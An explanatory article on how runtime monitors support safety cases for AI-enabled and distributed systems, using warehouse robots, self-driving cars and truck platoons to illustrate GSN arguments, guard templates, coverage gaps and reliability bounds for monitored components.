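# Runtime monitoring in safety cases for distributed AI systems

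## What a safety case is and what a runtime monitor adds to it

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators of railways, aircraft and medical devices often require one before they approve a product, and developers of self-driving vehicles and other AI systems now write them too. Developers prepare most of a safety case before release, relying on tests, design reviews and predictions about how the system will behave. Some of those predictions turn out to be wrong once the system is in use.

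AI components add to the difficulty because developers can test them only on a finite sample of situations and cannot list every situation that will occur in operation. Developers therefore add runtime monitors, which observe a running system and report whether a stated property holds. Monitoring is even harder in a distributed AI system, where AI components run on separate machines or as separate agents and affect one another's behaviour. Examples include convoys of self-driving trucks, teams of exploration rovers and groups of software agents working on a common task.

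### Claims, evidence and the Goal Structuring Notation

A claim is a statement in the safety case that needs support from further claims or from evidence. The claims form a hierarchy with one overall claim at the top.

In a hypothetical example, two warehouse robots, A and B, carry shelves through the same narrow aisle. The top claim is that they do not collide there. It is supported by one sub-claim for each robot, that the robot detects any obstacle in its path from at least 2 metres away and then stops within 1.2 metres. The evidence for each sub-claim is a report of tests in which the robot drove towards a stationary box at the aisle's speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. The argument also includes the assumption that the floor is dry, because the engineers measured the braking distance on dry concrete.

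Engineers often draw such an argument in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, defines the symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A circle holds a reference to an item of evidence, which GSN calls a solution. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short description of how the sub-claims support the claim above them. In the warehouse, the strategy would be "argument over each robot in turn". An oval marked A holds an assumption, and one marked J holds a justification for a choice the author made. Context elements state the scope, here the aisle and its speed limit. Lines with solid arrowheads connect claims to their support, and lines with hollow arrowheads connect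 claims to context and assumptions. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

Two of the standard's rules matter for monitoring. The first is that an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unproven, applies to the whole argument beneath the point where the author attaches it. If the floor is wet, both test reports lose their value. The second is that by drawing lines between claims, the author asserts that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that GSN only documents this assertion. Reviewers have to judge for themselves whether it is true.

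### How a monitor works

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes runtime monitoring as observing a system's current state to determine whether the system satisfies or violates predefined specifications. Most formal verification, by contrast, takes place before the system runs.

A monitor on robot A could check the property that the robot stops within 1.2 metres of travel after each obstacle detection. The robot's software emits a stream of time-stamped events, such as the detector finding an obstacle, the wheels turning by a certain amount, or the robot stopping. When a detection event arrives, the monitor stores the odometer reading and subtracts it from every later reading. If the robot stops after 1.1 metres, the monitor outputs the verdict "not violated". If the difference passes 1.2 metres while the wheels are still turning, the verdict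 is "violated". If the robot is still rolling at 0.7 metres, neither verdict is possible yet, and many monitors have a third verdict, "unknown", for such moments. In response to a violation, this monitor could trigger an emergency brake and alert the warehouse staff. Other monitors only write to a log.

This monitor starts timing only when the detector reports an obstacle. If the detector misses one, the robot can drive into it without the monitor recording a violation. This is a false all-clear, a report that nothing is wrong when a violation has occurred. The monitor therefore supports the part of the sub-claim about braking but not the part about detection.

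### What changes when the system is distributed

Suppose A and B enter the aisle from opposite ends. Each detects the other at 2 metres and brakes. Each needs 1.2 metres to stop, so together they need 2.4 metres but have only 2. They collide, although both detectors and both sets of brakes performed as specified.

A local monitor, which receives events from only one component, does not detect this. Each robot stopped after about 1 metre, within the 1.2-metre limit, because the other robot was in the way. Both monitors therefore report "not violated". The distance between the robots is a system-level property, meaning it depends on several components together, and neither robot's events contain it. The fault in the safety case is the step from the two sub-claims to the top claim, since the top claim is false even though both sub-claims are true.

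The engineers could repair the argument by adding a monitor for the aisle that receives the positions of both robots and orders both to stop when the gap between them falls to 3 metres. This allows 2.4 metres for braking and a margin of 0.6 metres. The monitor has to combine information from two machines, and *Runtime Verification for Decentralized and Distributed Systems* (Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez) surveys the obstacles. The machines may have no common clock. Messages between them can arrive late, out of order, twice or not at all, and each machine can fail independently of the others. Under these conditions, building a complete picture of the system's state is sometimes impossible even in theory, and where it is possible, it often takes too many messages to be practical.

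In the aisle, a clock error alone can use up the margin. Suppose B's clock runs 0.4 seconds ahead of A's. The position B stamps as 12:00:00 is then its position 0.4 seconds earlier, when it was 0.6 metres further away. The monitor calculates a gap of 3 metres when the true gap is 2.4, and orders a stop with no margin left. A lost message has a similar effect if the monitor keeps using B's last known position. If the computer hosting the monitor crashes, the robots receive no order to stop, just as when the aisle is clear, so they keep moving unless the engineers have programmed them to halt when the monitor's signal disappears.

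Engineers can choose where to do the monitoring. A central monitor is simpler to write, but the traffic to it grows with the number of machines, and it gives attackers a single target. Monitors placed beside the components need less communication, but engineers must split the property into parts that several monitors check in coordination. These monitors also take computing time from the machines they observe, which can alter the system's behaviour. Most of the methods that Francalanza and colleagues review assume that no component fails, so a developer who uses one of these in a safety case needs to state that assumption in the argument.

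### Three jobs in the argument

A monitor can support a safety case by triggering a response as a safeguard, providing evidence about performance, or checking that the argument's assumptions still hold. One monitor may do more than one of these jobs, but the developer must prove something different about it for each.

The aisle monitor is a safeguard of a well-established kind. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes a template for a system in which a safety monitor accompanies a machine-learning component. The developer has to show that the monitor detects the dangerous state early enough and that the response leads to a safe state. The robots approach each other at 3 metres per second, so they cover the 0.6-metre margin in 0.2 seconds. Position readings, radio messages, calculation and the brakes' reaction must all fit into that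 time. The robots respond by stopping, which is safe in a warehouse aisle but may not be for a truck on a motorway.

The developer also has to show that the safeguard works in the situations that call for it. If the robots approach head-on ten times a year and the monitor misses 1 per cent of these approaches, the expected number of unprotected approaches is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year. The 1 per cent must be the failure rate during head-on approaches, because the rate measured in ordinary operation can be much too low. For example, if the robots' traffic planner and the monitor use the same position beacons, one faulty beacon can both send the robots towards each other and prevent the monitor from detecting the approach.

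Monitors that trigger protective action typically signal only whether a constraint is violated, without a quantified confidence in the probability of failure (*CUBICS*, 2026), so they do not automatically show how safe the system is. A monitor's output is evidence about performance only if it bears on a particular claim. For this purpose, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to set up safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold, but may also be false if it doesn't, because the indicator does not register every way the claim can fail.

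Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how such measurements can become a number. Their example is a learned detector of traffic cones, part of a driving function that recognises roadworks. In tests before release it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so it found 95.66 per cent of them. During simulated drives, a monitor compares the detector's output with the cones actually present and counts a violation for every video frame in which the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After ten frames, with *r* frames free of violations and *s* frames with one, it calculates

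belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Ten clean frames give a belief of 0.83, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17. With two violations among the ten, belief falls to 0.67 and disbelief rises to 0.17. The method then merges these values with the existing confidence in the claim, using a rule that raises confidence slowly after clean frames and lowers it at once after a violation. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule over a standard Bayesian update so that a violation has an immediate effect even after a long good record. In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and belief in the claim dropped and then recovered gradually.

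The monitor can count missed cones only because the simulator supplies the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) call monitoring a learned component particularly difficult for this reason, and they propose building monitors using deliberately degraded data. The counting rule also treats a frame with no cones in range as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the detector without testing it. A developer who uses a monitor as evidence must therefore show how the monitor determines the correct answers it compares against, and that the situations it counts resemble those the claim covers. The method also treats successive groups of ten frames as independent, which is doubtful for consecutive frames of the same scene; Herd and Heinemann plan to relax that assumption in later work.

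Runtime monitors can also check the assumptions behind a safety case. The aisle monitor's 3-metre threshold for ordering a stop is enough only while the floor is dry. If water lengthens each robot's braking distance from 1.2 to 1.6 metres, the two need 3.2 metres, and the order comes too late even though the monitor is working correctly. A wheel-slip sensor could warn the staff, before any two robots meet, that the argument no longer applies.

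Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive such checks from the safety case itself. For each element of the argument, they ask which foreseeable events during operation could defeat it. Safety engineers call such a stated reason for doubt a defeater. For each event, they define what to monitor and the trigger at which someone must act. Their example is a self-driving car's object detector, and the table gives four of their monitors.

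| What the argument relies on | What the monitor records | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The tests matched the conditions of use | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the test images |
| The car runs the approved software | Software version | An unapproved version is running |
| The camera is accurate | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
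| Lidar (laser ranging) data reach the detector | Availability of the lidar | No output to the detector |

Some of these monitors are sensors and others are office procedures, such as keeping maintenance records. When a trigger fires, the responsible organisation works out which parts of the argument it affects. The organisation then either documents why the system is still safe enough or takes action, such as lowering the speed limit or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. The developer has to justify each trigger and show that someone will receive the alarm and act on it. The developer also has to defend the list of assumptions, because an event that nobody foresaw has no monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated the method on a simplified example and left evaluating the resulting monitors in operation to later studies.

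Some designers separate these jobs in the software. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses one type of monitor for assumptions and another for confidence scores, and links the outputs of both to elements of the GSN diagram. *ACCESS* (2024) uses a dynamic assurance case, in which software re-evaluates parts of the safety case with data from operation. This software is allowed to report its result to the system but not to take control of it. The safeguards keep that control, and the developer has to prove their speed and reliability separately.

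### Coverage

Any monitor supports the argument only for what it observes. Monitor coverage is the share of components, properties, operating conditions and time that the monitors observe. In the warehouse aisle, coverage could have gaps in each of these.

The aisle monitor receives positions from robots A and B. A cleaning machine from another manufacturer sends no position, so it is a component outside the monitor's coverage. The monitor checks the distance between the two robots but not whether a load sticks out at the front, so a shelf that overhangs by 70 centimetres is a gap in the properties it checks. The position beacons may work in a half-empty aisle but lose their signal when metal goods fill the shelves, which is a gap in the operating conditions. Coverage also has gaps in time. A monitor that receives five readings a second gets no new data for 0.2 seconds between readings, long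 enough for two approaching robots to use up the whole margin of 0.6 metres. Longer gaps occur whenever the monitor restarts for an update while the robots keep working.

Gaps in coverage compound across dimensions. If monitors cover nine tenths of each of four dimensions and the gaps are independent, they cover 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the combinations. This percentage is a poor measure of risk because some combinations are more dangerous than others, and the unobserved third may contain most of the likely collisions.

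Indicators can rarely cover every claim in a safety case. Ratiu and colleagues observe that the safety case for an automated vehicle is so large that developers can attach indicators to only some of its claims. They propose a second layer of monitors to test whether the selection was good enough. One of these detects accidents and other losses that happened while every indicator lower in the argument stayed within its threshold. This reveals gaps in coverage, but only after a loss has occurred.

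## Templates for arguing that a monitored AI component is safe

A developer who adds a monitor to an AI component can build the safety argument from a template. The template sets out the claims that this kind of safety case needs, and the developer supplies the evidence and reasoning for a particular system. Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote a set of these templates for Dstl, the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. They regard the templates as an aid to the developer's own thinking rather than forms to fill in.

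The templates include one for monitors because learned sensors are often too unreliable by themselves. One example is YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in images. It found 87 per cent of the traffic lights in a test, which is far too few for a car that must stop at every red light. To make the system less dependent on the sensor, the developer can add a simpler component alongside it, which engineers can verify by established methods.

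### The claims and their evidence

The Adelard templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. It resembles GSN, but each step also includes a side claim stating why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. In the warehouse aisle, where both robots braked as specified and still collided, the engineers would have had to defend a side claim that two robots cannot meet if each stops within 1.2 metres, and they would have found by arithmetic that it was false.

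In the monitor template, the top claim is that the monitored sensor has the safety property that the rest of the system needs. Three claims support it:

- The sensor reaches a stated level of performance.
- The guards, Adelard's name for the checking parts of a monitor, detect when the system leaves its permitted operating region.
- A recovery action then brings the system back into that region or into a safe state.

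Bloomfield and colleagues consider this structure unremarkable. The difficult part is justifying the side claim that the sensor, guards and recovery action together deliver the property.

The developer first has to find an operating region that is safe, leaves the system enough freedom to do its work, and has limits that engineers can verify more easily than the AI component itself. If the limits are too tight, the recovery action keeps interrupting normal operation.

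An environment guard checks whether the surroundings suit the sensor. On a drone, the guard can be a photocell that detects when there is too little light for the camera. A health guard checks for signs that the learned model is performing poorly on an input, and a behaviour guard compares the model's inputs and outputs with fixed limits.

Environment and health guards often use confidence scores, but not every score suits both purposes. In one method, a neural network learns to output a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 along with its prediction *P*. During training, the software calculates the network's error from the blend

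*cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*,

where *T* is the correct answer. A low *c* moves the blend towards the correct answer, so the network reduces its error by giving low confidence to predictions that are likely to be wrong. A penalty for low values prevents it from doing this every time. The score can reveal inputs unlike the training data, which makes it useful in an environment guard. It is not a probability, however, so engineers must find a suitable threshold by testing and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

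Another method makes small random changes to the input, mostly to the features that influenced the prediction most, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. If the model still predicts "pedestrian" for 90 of 100 altered images, the confidence is 0.9. This method suits a health guard because it reveals unstable predictions, but it does not suit an environment guard because a model may give the same wrong answer to all 100 versions of an object unlike any in its training data.

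The evidence needed depends on the type of guard. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery software, so design documents, specifications and test reports can support most claims about them. Bench tests may be enough for a photocell. For a guard that uses confidence scores, the developer also needs trials and simulations, probably with more varied data than testing the model itself required. If a score comes with a mathematical proof, the developer has to show that the proof's assumptions hold in operation.

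Guards can still miss errors that stay within the limits. A tiny change in an image can make a learned sensor's output jump from one permitted value to another. A behaviour guard then reports "not violated", although the jump suggests that the output is unreliable.

### A worked example

Suppose robot A in the warehouse finds obstacles with a camera and a neural network. The network misses the obstacle in 1 in 1,000 encounters, and without a monitor each miss would end in a collision. The operator accepts at most one collision in 20,000 encounters. The engineers add a laser scanner at ankle height, with conventional software that triggers a stop when anything comes within 1.5 metres. The template, adapted to this robot, gives the following claims.

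| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 | Tests with images from the aisle | The warehouse now stores goods that the test images did not show |
| The scanner detects the obstacles that the network misses | Trials with obstacles that the network has missed | All the trial obstacles were cardboard boxes |
| The robot stops before it touches the obstacle | Timing analysis and brake tests with a full load | Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance |
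| The scanner does not fail for the same reasons as the network | Separate computers and power supplies, joint trials in glare and dust | Some materials are hard for both to detect |
| Side claim: together, these keep collisions below 1 in 20,000 | Calculation of the remaining failure rate | Some obstacles never cross the scanner's beam |

For the claim about stopping, the engineers need a time budget. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs 1.2 metres to brake. The 1.5-metre threshold therefore leaves 0.3 metres, or 0.2 seconds, before the brakes must take hold. The scanner sweeps the aisle 20 times a second, and the software waits until two consecutive sweeps show the obstacle, so that a speck of dust does not stop the robot. Detection therefore takes up to 0.1 seconds. If calculation and brake reaction take another 0.05 seconds, 0.05 seconds remain. Waiting for a third sweep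 would prevent more false alarms but use up that margin.

Independence is harder to establish. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the guard a different type of input and its own computer. The scanner has both, and glare that blinds the camera does not affect its laser. But a pallet wrapped in clear plastic film may be hard for the network to recognise and may also let the laser beam through. If the developer cannot rule out common causes of failure like this, Bloomfield and colleagues allow a weaker claim of partial independence, provided the developer accounts for the remaining dependence when estimating confidence.

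The degree of dependence between sensors can matter more than the quality of either one. In another of their examples, two cameras with different detection algorithms each find 85 per cent of vehicles. If their failures are independent, both cameras miss about 2 per cent of vehicles (0.15 × 0.15). If they always miss the same vehicles, both miss 15 per cent, and the second camera detects no additional vehicles.

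### Defeaters and the choice of what to monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues gathered defeaters for the monitor template at workshops with defence staff and outside experts. They distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If the scanner fails to detect a pallet in a trial, the result rebuts the claim that the scanner detects what the network misses. If all the trial obstacles were cardboard boxes, this undercuts the claim, which may still be true but has lost its support.

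The list from the workshops applies to almost any monitored component. The guard may be too slow, the tests may not cover the whole operating region, or the data passing between sensor and guard may be corrupt. An oversensitive guard can create a hazard elsewhere, for example when a robot stops so abruptly that a forklift hits it from behind. The developer can respond with more evidence, a simpler guard or a narrower claim. Sometimes it helps to change the argument, for instance by claiming that the guard fails rarely enough rather than that it is correct. The monitor template does not cover deliberate attacks or the role of people who must take over when a monitor fails, so the developer has to deal with these separately.

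Hawkins and Ryan Conmy decide what to monitor by identifying defeaters that appear only after release. In the GSN diagram, they attach a challenge claim to each element that such a defeater could undermine. Below each challenge, they note the counter-evidence, which is the observation that would show the challenge is true. Each item of counter-evidence becomes a monitoring requirement.

In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's self-driving car example, one claim is that the object detector meets its safety requirement. The challenge to this claim is that the detector does not meet the requirement on the road. The counter-evidence is the number of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet, and the trigger is a rate 10 per cent above the one found in tests. They can allow this margin because the detector did much better in the tests than required. For example, if the requirement allowed two misses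 per 1,000 miles and the tests found one, the trigger would be 1.1 misses, which is still within the requirement.

An alarm of this kind may mean that the tests were unrepresentative, the surroundings have changed, another subsystem is performing poorly, or the engineers set the trigger badly. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region. If other sensors made up for the missed detections, the operator can record this in the safety case as a rebuttal.

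This method ties every monitor to a claim, so reviewers can see which claims have no monitor. For the warehouse robot, the operator would measure the stopping distance daily and check delivery records for new types of packaging. The operator may still be unable to obtain the data that a monitor needs. For example, counting missed pedestrians, like counting missed traffic cones, requires a second source of information.

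### Layers of guards and the problem of perception

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why critical systems with AI components need monitors. If engineers know only that a system has run for a given time without failure, the chance that it will run that long again without failure is about 50 per cent. Airliners may have at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support such a claim, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Aircraft engineers therefore also examine the design until they understand why it works, but nobody understands a large neural network this way.

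The argument for runtime verification is that engineers can check the required property in the situations that actually occur, which are far fewer than all those that could occur. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend arranging the checks in layers, ending with guards that engineers can fully verify.

A guard's value depends on how it gets information about its surroundings. If a drone has to stay within a block of airspace, the guard needs only the drone's position, which a conventional navigation system supplies. A self-driving car's guard needs the locations of other road users, and often only machine learning can provide these in enough detail. If the guard takes this information from the driving software, any pedestrian the software misses is also missing from the guard's data. The guard then wrongly approves a manoeuvre that leads to a collision.

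Perception can also fail when the sensors do detect something. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The classification then changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so the software never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now use better ways of combining sensor data, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

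Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that current research on more robust networks solves the problem. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image do not alter the answer of a relatively simple network, but they cannot prove this for the object detector of a self-driving car. A network can also be robust and still wrong. Adding a second, differently trained perception system usually helps, but engineers cannot feasibly demonstrate that the two fail independently, because this would take as much testing as the original problem. Some situations are difficult for any system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, and Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included that.

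A guard can instead be built without machine learning, such as a simple automatic emergency brake. Engineers can verify it, but its responses are crude and it covers only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections.

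They therefore propose combining the two kinds of guard, as nuclear power plants combine different protection systems. A control system manages normal operation, a limitation system intervenes when values drift towards unsafe levels, and a separate shutdown system guarantees safety. The limitation system is useful even if it is imperfect, because it makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a cardboard box. The main system recognises the box and plans to drive over it. An emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstacle at close range and stop the car hard. A middle layer, which uses machine learning but treats every object as something to avoid, could change lanes earlier. The safety case then relies on the brake for safety and on the middle layer only for the weaker claim that the brake rarely has to act. The table gives Bloomfield and Rushby's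 assessment of five possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| A guard checks planned actions using the main system's own perception | No |
| The guard has a separate learned perception system | No, unless the two are compared with each other |
| Two different learned systems build one shared picture, which the guard uses | Weakly |
| A conventional guard without machine learning serves as backup | Yes, if it covers the relevant hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
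| A shared picture, a guard for actions and a conventional backup | Yes, with fewer interventions by the backup |

In another version, the car has several conventional backups and selects one according to the driving situation. It could use radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras that look further ahead, combined with a lower speed, on a highway. The component that recognises the situation then needs assurance too.

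Layers also affect one another. The main system may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because that manoeuvre would trigger the emergency brake. The backup also needs the authority to overrule the main system, which monitors on some spacecraft have.

### A second channel that is "possibly perfect"

It is tempting to calculate the benefit of a backup by multiplication. If two systems each fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, both would fail together on 1 in 100 million. This is correct only if their failures are independent. According to Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, the probability that channels A and B both fail is

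pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B)).

Here pfd is the probability of failure on demand, and θ measures how difficult a given demand is for each channel. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is difficult, and each channel fails on half of the difficult demands and on no others. Each channel then has a failure probability of 0.005, and multiplying these gives 0.000025. But both fail on a quarter of the difficult demands, so the actual probability of joint failure is 0.0025, a hundred times as much.

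Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the two channels fail independently. Channel A is a conventional, complex system that probably contains faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. In the basic case, they assume that either channel can bring the system to a safe state.

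In this context, perfect software is software that never fails in operation, however long it runs. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, measures failure against the critical claims in the safety case, because a specification may itself contain mistakes. Reviewers can rarely be certain that software is perfect, but they may accept that it has a chance of being so, and that this chance grows with more verification. The remaining doubt is the probability that B is not perfect, pnp(B). The result is

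probability of system failure ≤ pfd(A) × pnp(B).

If channel B is perfect, it brings the system to a safe state on every demand, so the system does not fail. If B is imperfect, at worst it fails whenever channel A does, so the system fails as often as A. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that B is imperfect and A fails. For example, if A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

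The multiplication still requires a form of independence in which, once both probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on the next demand. This is much easier to accept than the assumption that A and B fail independently, because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand cannot both make A fail and make B imperfect.

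In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, point out that the bound holds at the aleatory level, which concerns chance in the demands. An assessor's uncertainty about the two probabilities is separate, and Zhao and colleagues observe that beliefs about the two will not be independent.

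Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the development team was good or careless. With a good team, A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. With a careless team, the figures are 1 in 100 and 10 per cent. Multiplying A's average failure rate by B's average chance of being imperfect gives 0.00505 × 0.055, or about 0.00028. The correct calculation multiplies the two figures for each team first and then averages the results, which gives about 0.0005, nearly twice as much.

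The result also limits which components can serve as channel B. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider it unlikely that a possibly perfect machine-learning model exists for any real-world application, because failures are too easy to find. Channel B should therefore be conventional software. Even then, reviewers need a reason for the figure they assign to pnp(B). *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* covers one source of evidence, operating experience with earlier, similar systems.

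The scanner on the warehouse robot does not qualify, however well its software is written. The safety case needs to claim protection from all obstacles, and the raised forks of a forklift pass above the scanner's ankle-height beam. Even if the scanner stops the robot for every object that crosses the beam, it is certainly imperfect for that claim, so pnp(B) is 1 and the bound is the network's own failure rate of 0.001.

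### Monitors that cover only some failures

The scanner still prevents many collisions, and a different formula estimates how many remain. Let *p* be the failure rate of the monitored component, *c* the share of its failures that fall within the monitor's scope, and *s* the monitor's success rate within that scope. The monitor catches a share *cs* of all failures, so the remaining failure rate is

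*p*(1 − *cs*).

For the robot, *p* is 0.001. Suppose 90 per cent of the obstacles the network misses cross the scanner's beam, and the scanner stops the robot in time for 99 per cent of these. The table shows the result and two possible improvements.

| Scope *c* | Success rate *s* | Remaining failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.00011 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.00010 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00002 |

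The operator's limit of 1 collision in 20,000 is a rate of 0.00005, and the original scanner's rate is 0.00011, about twice that. Making the scanner ten times less likely to fail within its scope barely helps, because obstacles that never cross the beam account for 0.0001 of the rate. Even a flawless scanner at ankle height would leave twice as many collisions as the operator accepts. Adding a second beam that raises the scope to 99 per cent brings the rate well below the limit.

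As with the aisle monitor, *c* and *s* must describe the situations that call for protection, which here are the encounters where the network fails. Placing ordinary boxes in front of the robot would be an easy way to measure *s*, but the network rarely misses them. If the objects it misses are also hard for the scanner to detect, the failures of the network and the scanner are correlated, and the measured *s* is too high.

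If a fifth of the missed obstacles within the scanner's scope are pallets in clear film, and the scanner detects only 60 per cent of these, its true success rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.91. The remaining failure rate then rises from 0.00011 to 0.00018. If all the missed obstacles within its scope were such pallets, the rate would be 0.00046. The error would not show in the formula, because the engineers would still be entering 0.99.

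One remedy is to test the monitor on the component's actual failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The component may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2 per cent of cases, and the developer must show this with 99.99 per cent confidence. If the developer relied on tests alone, the component would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images.

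Kläs and colleagues then allow for use outside the intended conditions, for example when the car crosses into France. They assume that this happens in 0.05 per cent of cases and that the component always fails there. This lowers the permitted failure rate in tests from 0.2 to 0.15 per cent. A monitor that detects some of the failures on German roads slightly more than makes up for the loss. Their bound on the rate of undetected failures is

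*p*(test) × (1 − *p*(out) − *p*(detect)) + *p*(out),

where *p*(test) is the failure rate supported by tests, *p*(out) the share of use outside the intended conditions, and *p*(detect) the share of failures that the monitor catches. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures. This is more than 40 per cent, but with so few failures, the developer can claim only about 30 per cent at the required confidence. The monitor raises the permitted failure rate in tests from 0.15 to 0.21 per cent.

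In this bound, *p*(detect) plays the same role as *cs*. Because *p*(detect) comes from a sample of actual failures, it already includes the effect of any correlation, if the sample is representative. If 1 label in 1,000 in the test data is wrong, the number of misses in the first calculation must stay below 64 instead of 149.

Improving the monitor's performance on German roads does not reduce the last term, *p*(out). Checking the car's GPS position can reduce it, and the effect is easy to estimate. The effect of more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs is hard to estimate, because developers have no representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to include them in the calculation.

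Collecting enough failures is hard in practice. To claim with 99.99 per cent confidence that the scanner catches 99 per cent of the network's misses within its scope, the engineers would need 917 such misses, and the scanner would have to catch every one. Since the network misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and 90 per cent of those misses are within scope, this would take about a million encounters with obstacles. The engineers could stage difficult encounters to save time, but they would then have to show that these resemble real ones. They could also gather failures during operation, which suits systems that send back regular telemetry, such as NASA's mapping rovers.

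## A truck platoon that checks its safety certificates while driving

The templates described so far suit a developer who knows the whole system before release. Trucks that drive in convoy may come from different manufacturers and meet for the first time on the motorway, so no single developer can analyse every pair. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes that each truck carry part of its safety case in machine-readable form. The trucks' computers compare these parts when the convoy forms and re-evaluate them during the drive.

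The example is a platoon of two trucks, with a human driving the leader. Software running on both trucks controls the follower's speed so that the follower can stay close behind in the slipstream and save fuel. The study does not specifically address learned components, but later projects have used the same kind of certificate for drones with neural networks.

### A claim about two trucks

The distance between the trucks is a system-level property, like the gap between the warehouse robots. Reich and colleagues therefore make the top claim about the platoon and divide it into requirements for two roles, leader and follower. Any truck that meets a role's requirements can fill that role.

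Reich and colleagues still give the follower the main responsibility for keeping the distance, because only the follower can bring the platoon to a safe state when the radio link fails, and they do not want to rely on the leader's driver for this. The leader only has to report its speed, which its own sensors measure better than the follower can from behind. In earlier projects, the researchers found it a good rule to minimise what one truck needs from the other, since manufacturers must agree on an interface for each dependency.

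### How much distance is safe

Reich and colleagues take their definition of a safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving that Intel and Mobileye published in 2017. The safe distance *d* is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*c*).

If the result is negative, *d* is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

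- *v* is the follower's speed and *u* is the leader's speed.
- *ρ* (rho) is the follower's reaction time.
- *a* is the follower's greatest possible acceleration during the reaction time.
- *b* is the weakest deceleration with which the follower then brakes.
- *c* is the strongest deceleration the leader can achieve.

The first term is the distance the follower covers at constant speed before it reacts. The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates during that time, and the third is its braking distance from the resulting higher speed. The formula leaves out the reaction time of the leader's driver because the platoon's motion stays the same until the driver brakes.

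Suppose both trucks drive at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with *a* = 1, *b* = 5 and *c* = 7 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the follower needs about 69 metres to stop and the leader about 45, so the gap must be at least 24 metres. With a reaction time of 1.0 second, the follower needs about 93 metres and the gap must be about 48.

Many of these values change during a journey. The road surface affects both trucks' brakes, and a truck's mass depends heavily on its load. Rain can also slow the Wi-Fi link between the trucks, which lengthens the follower's reaction time.

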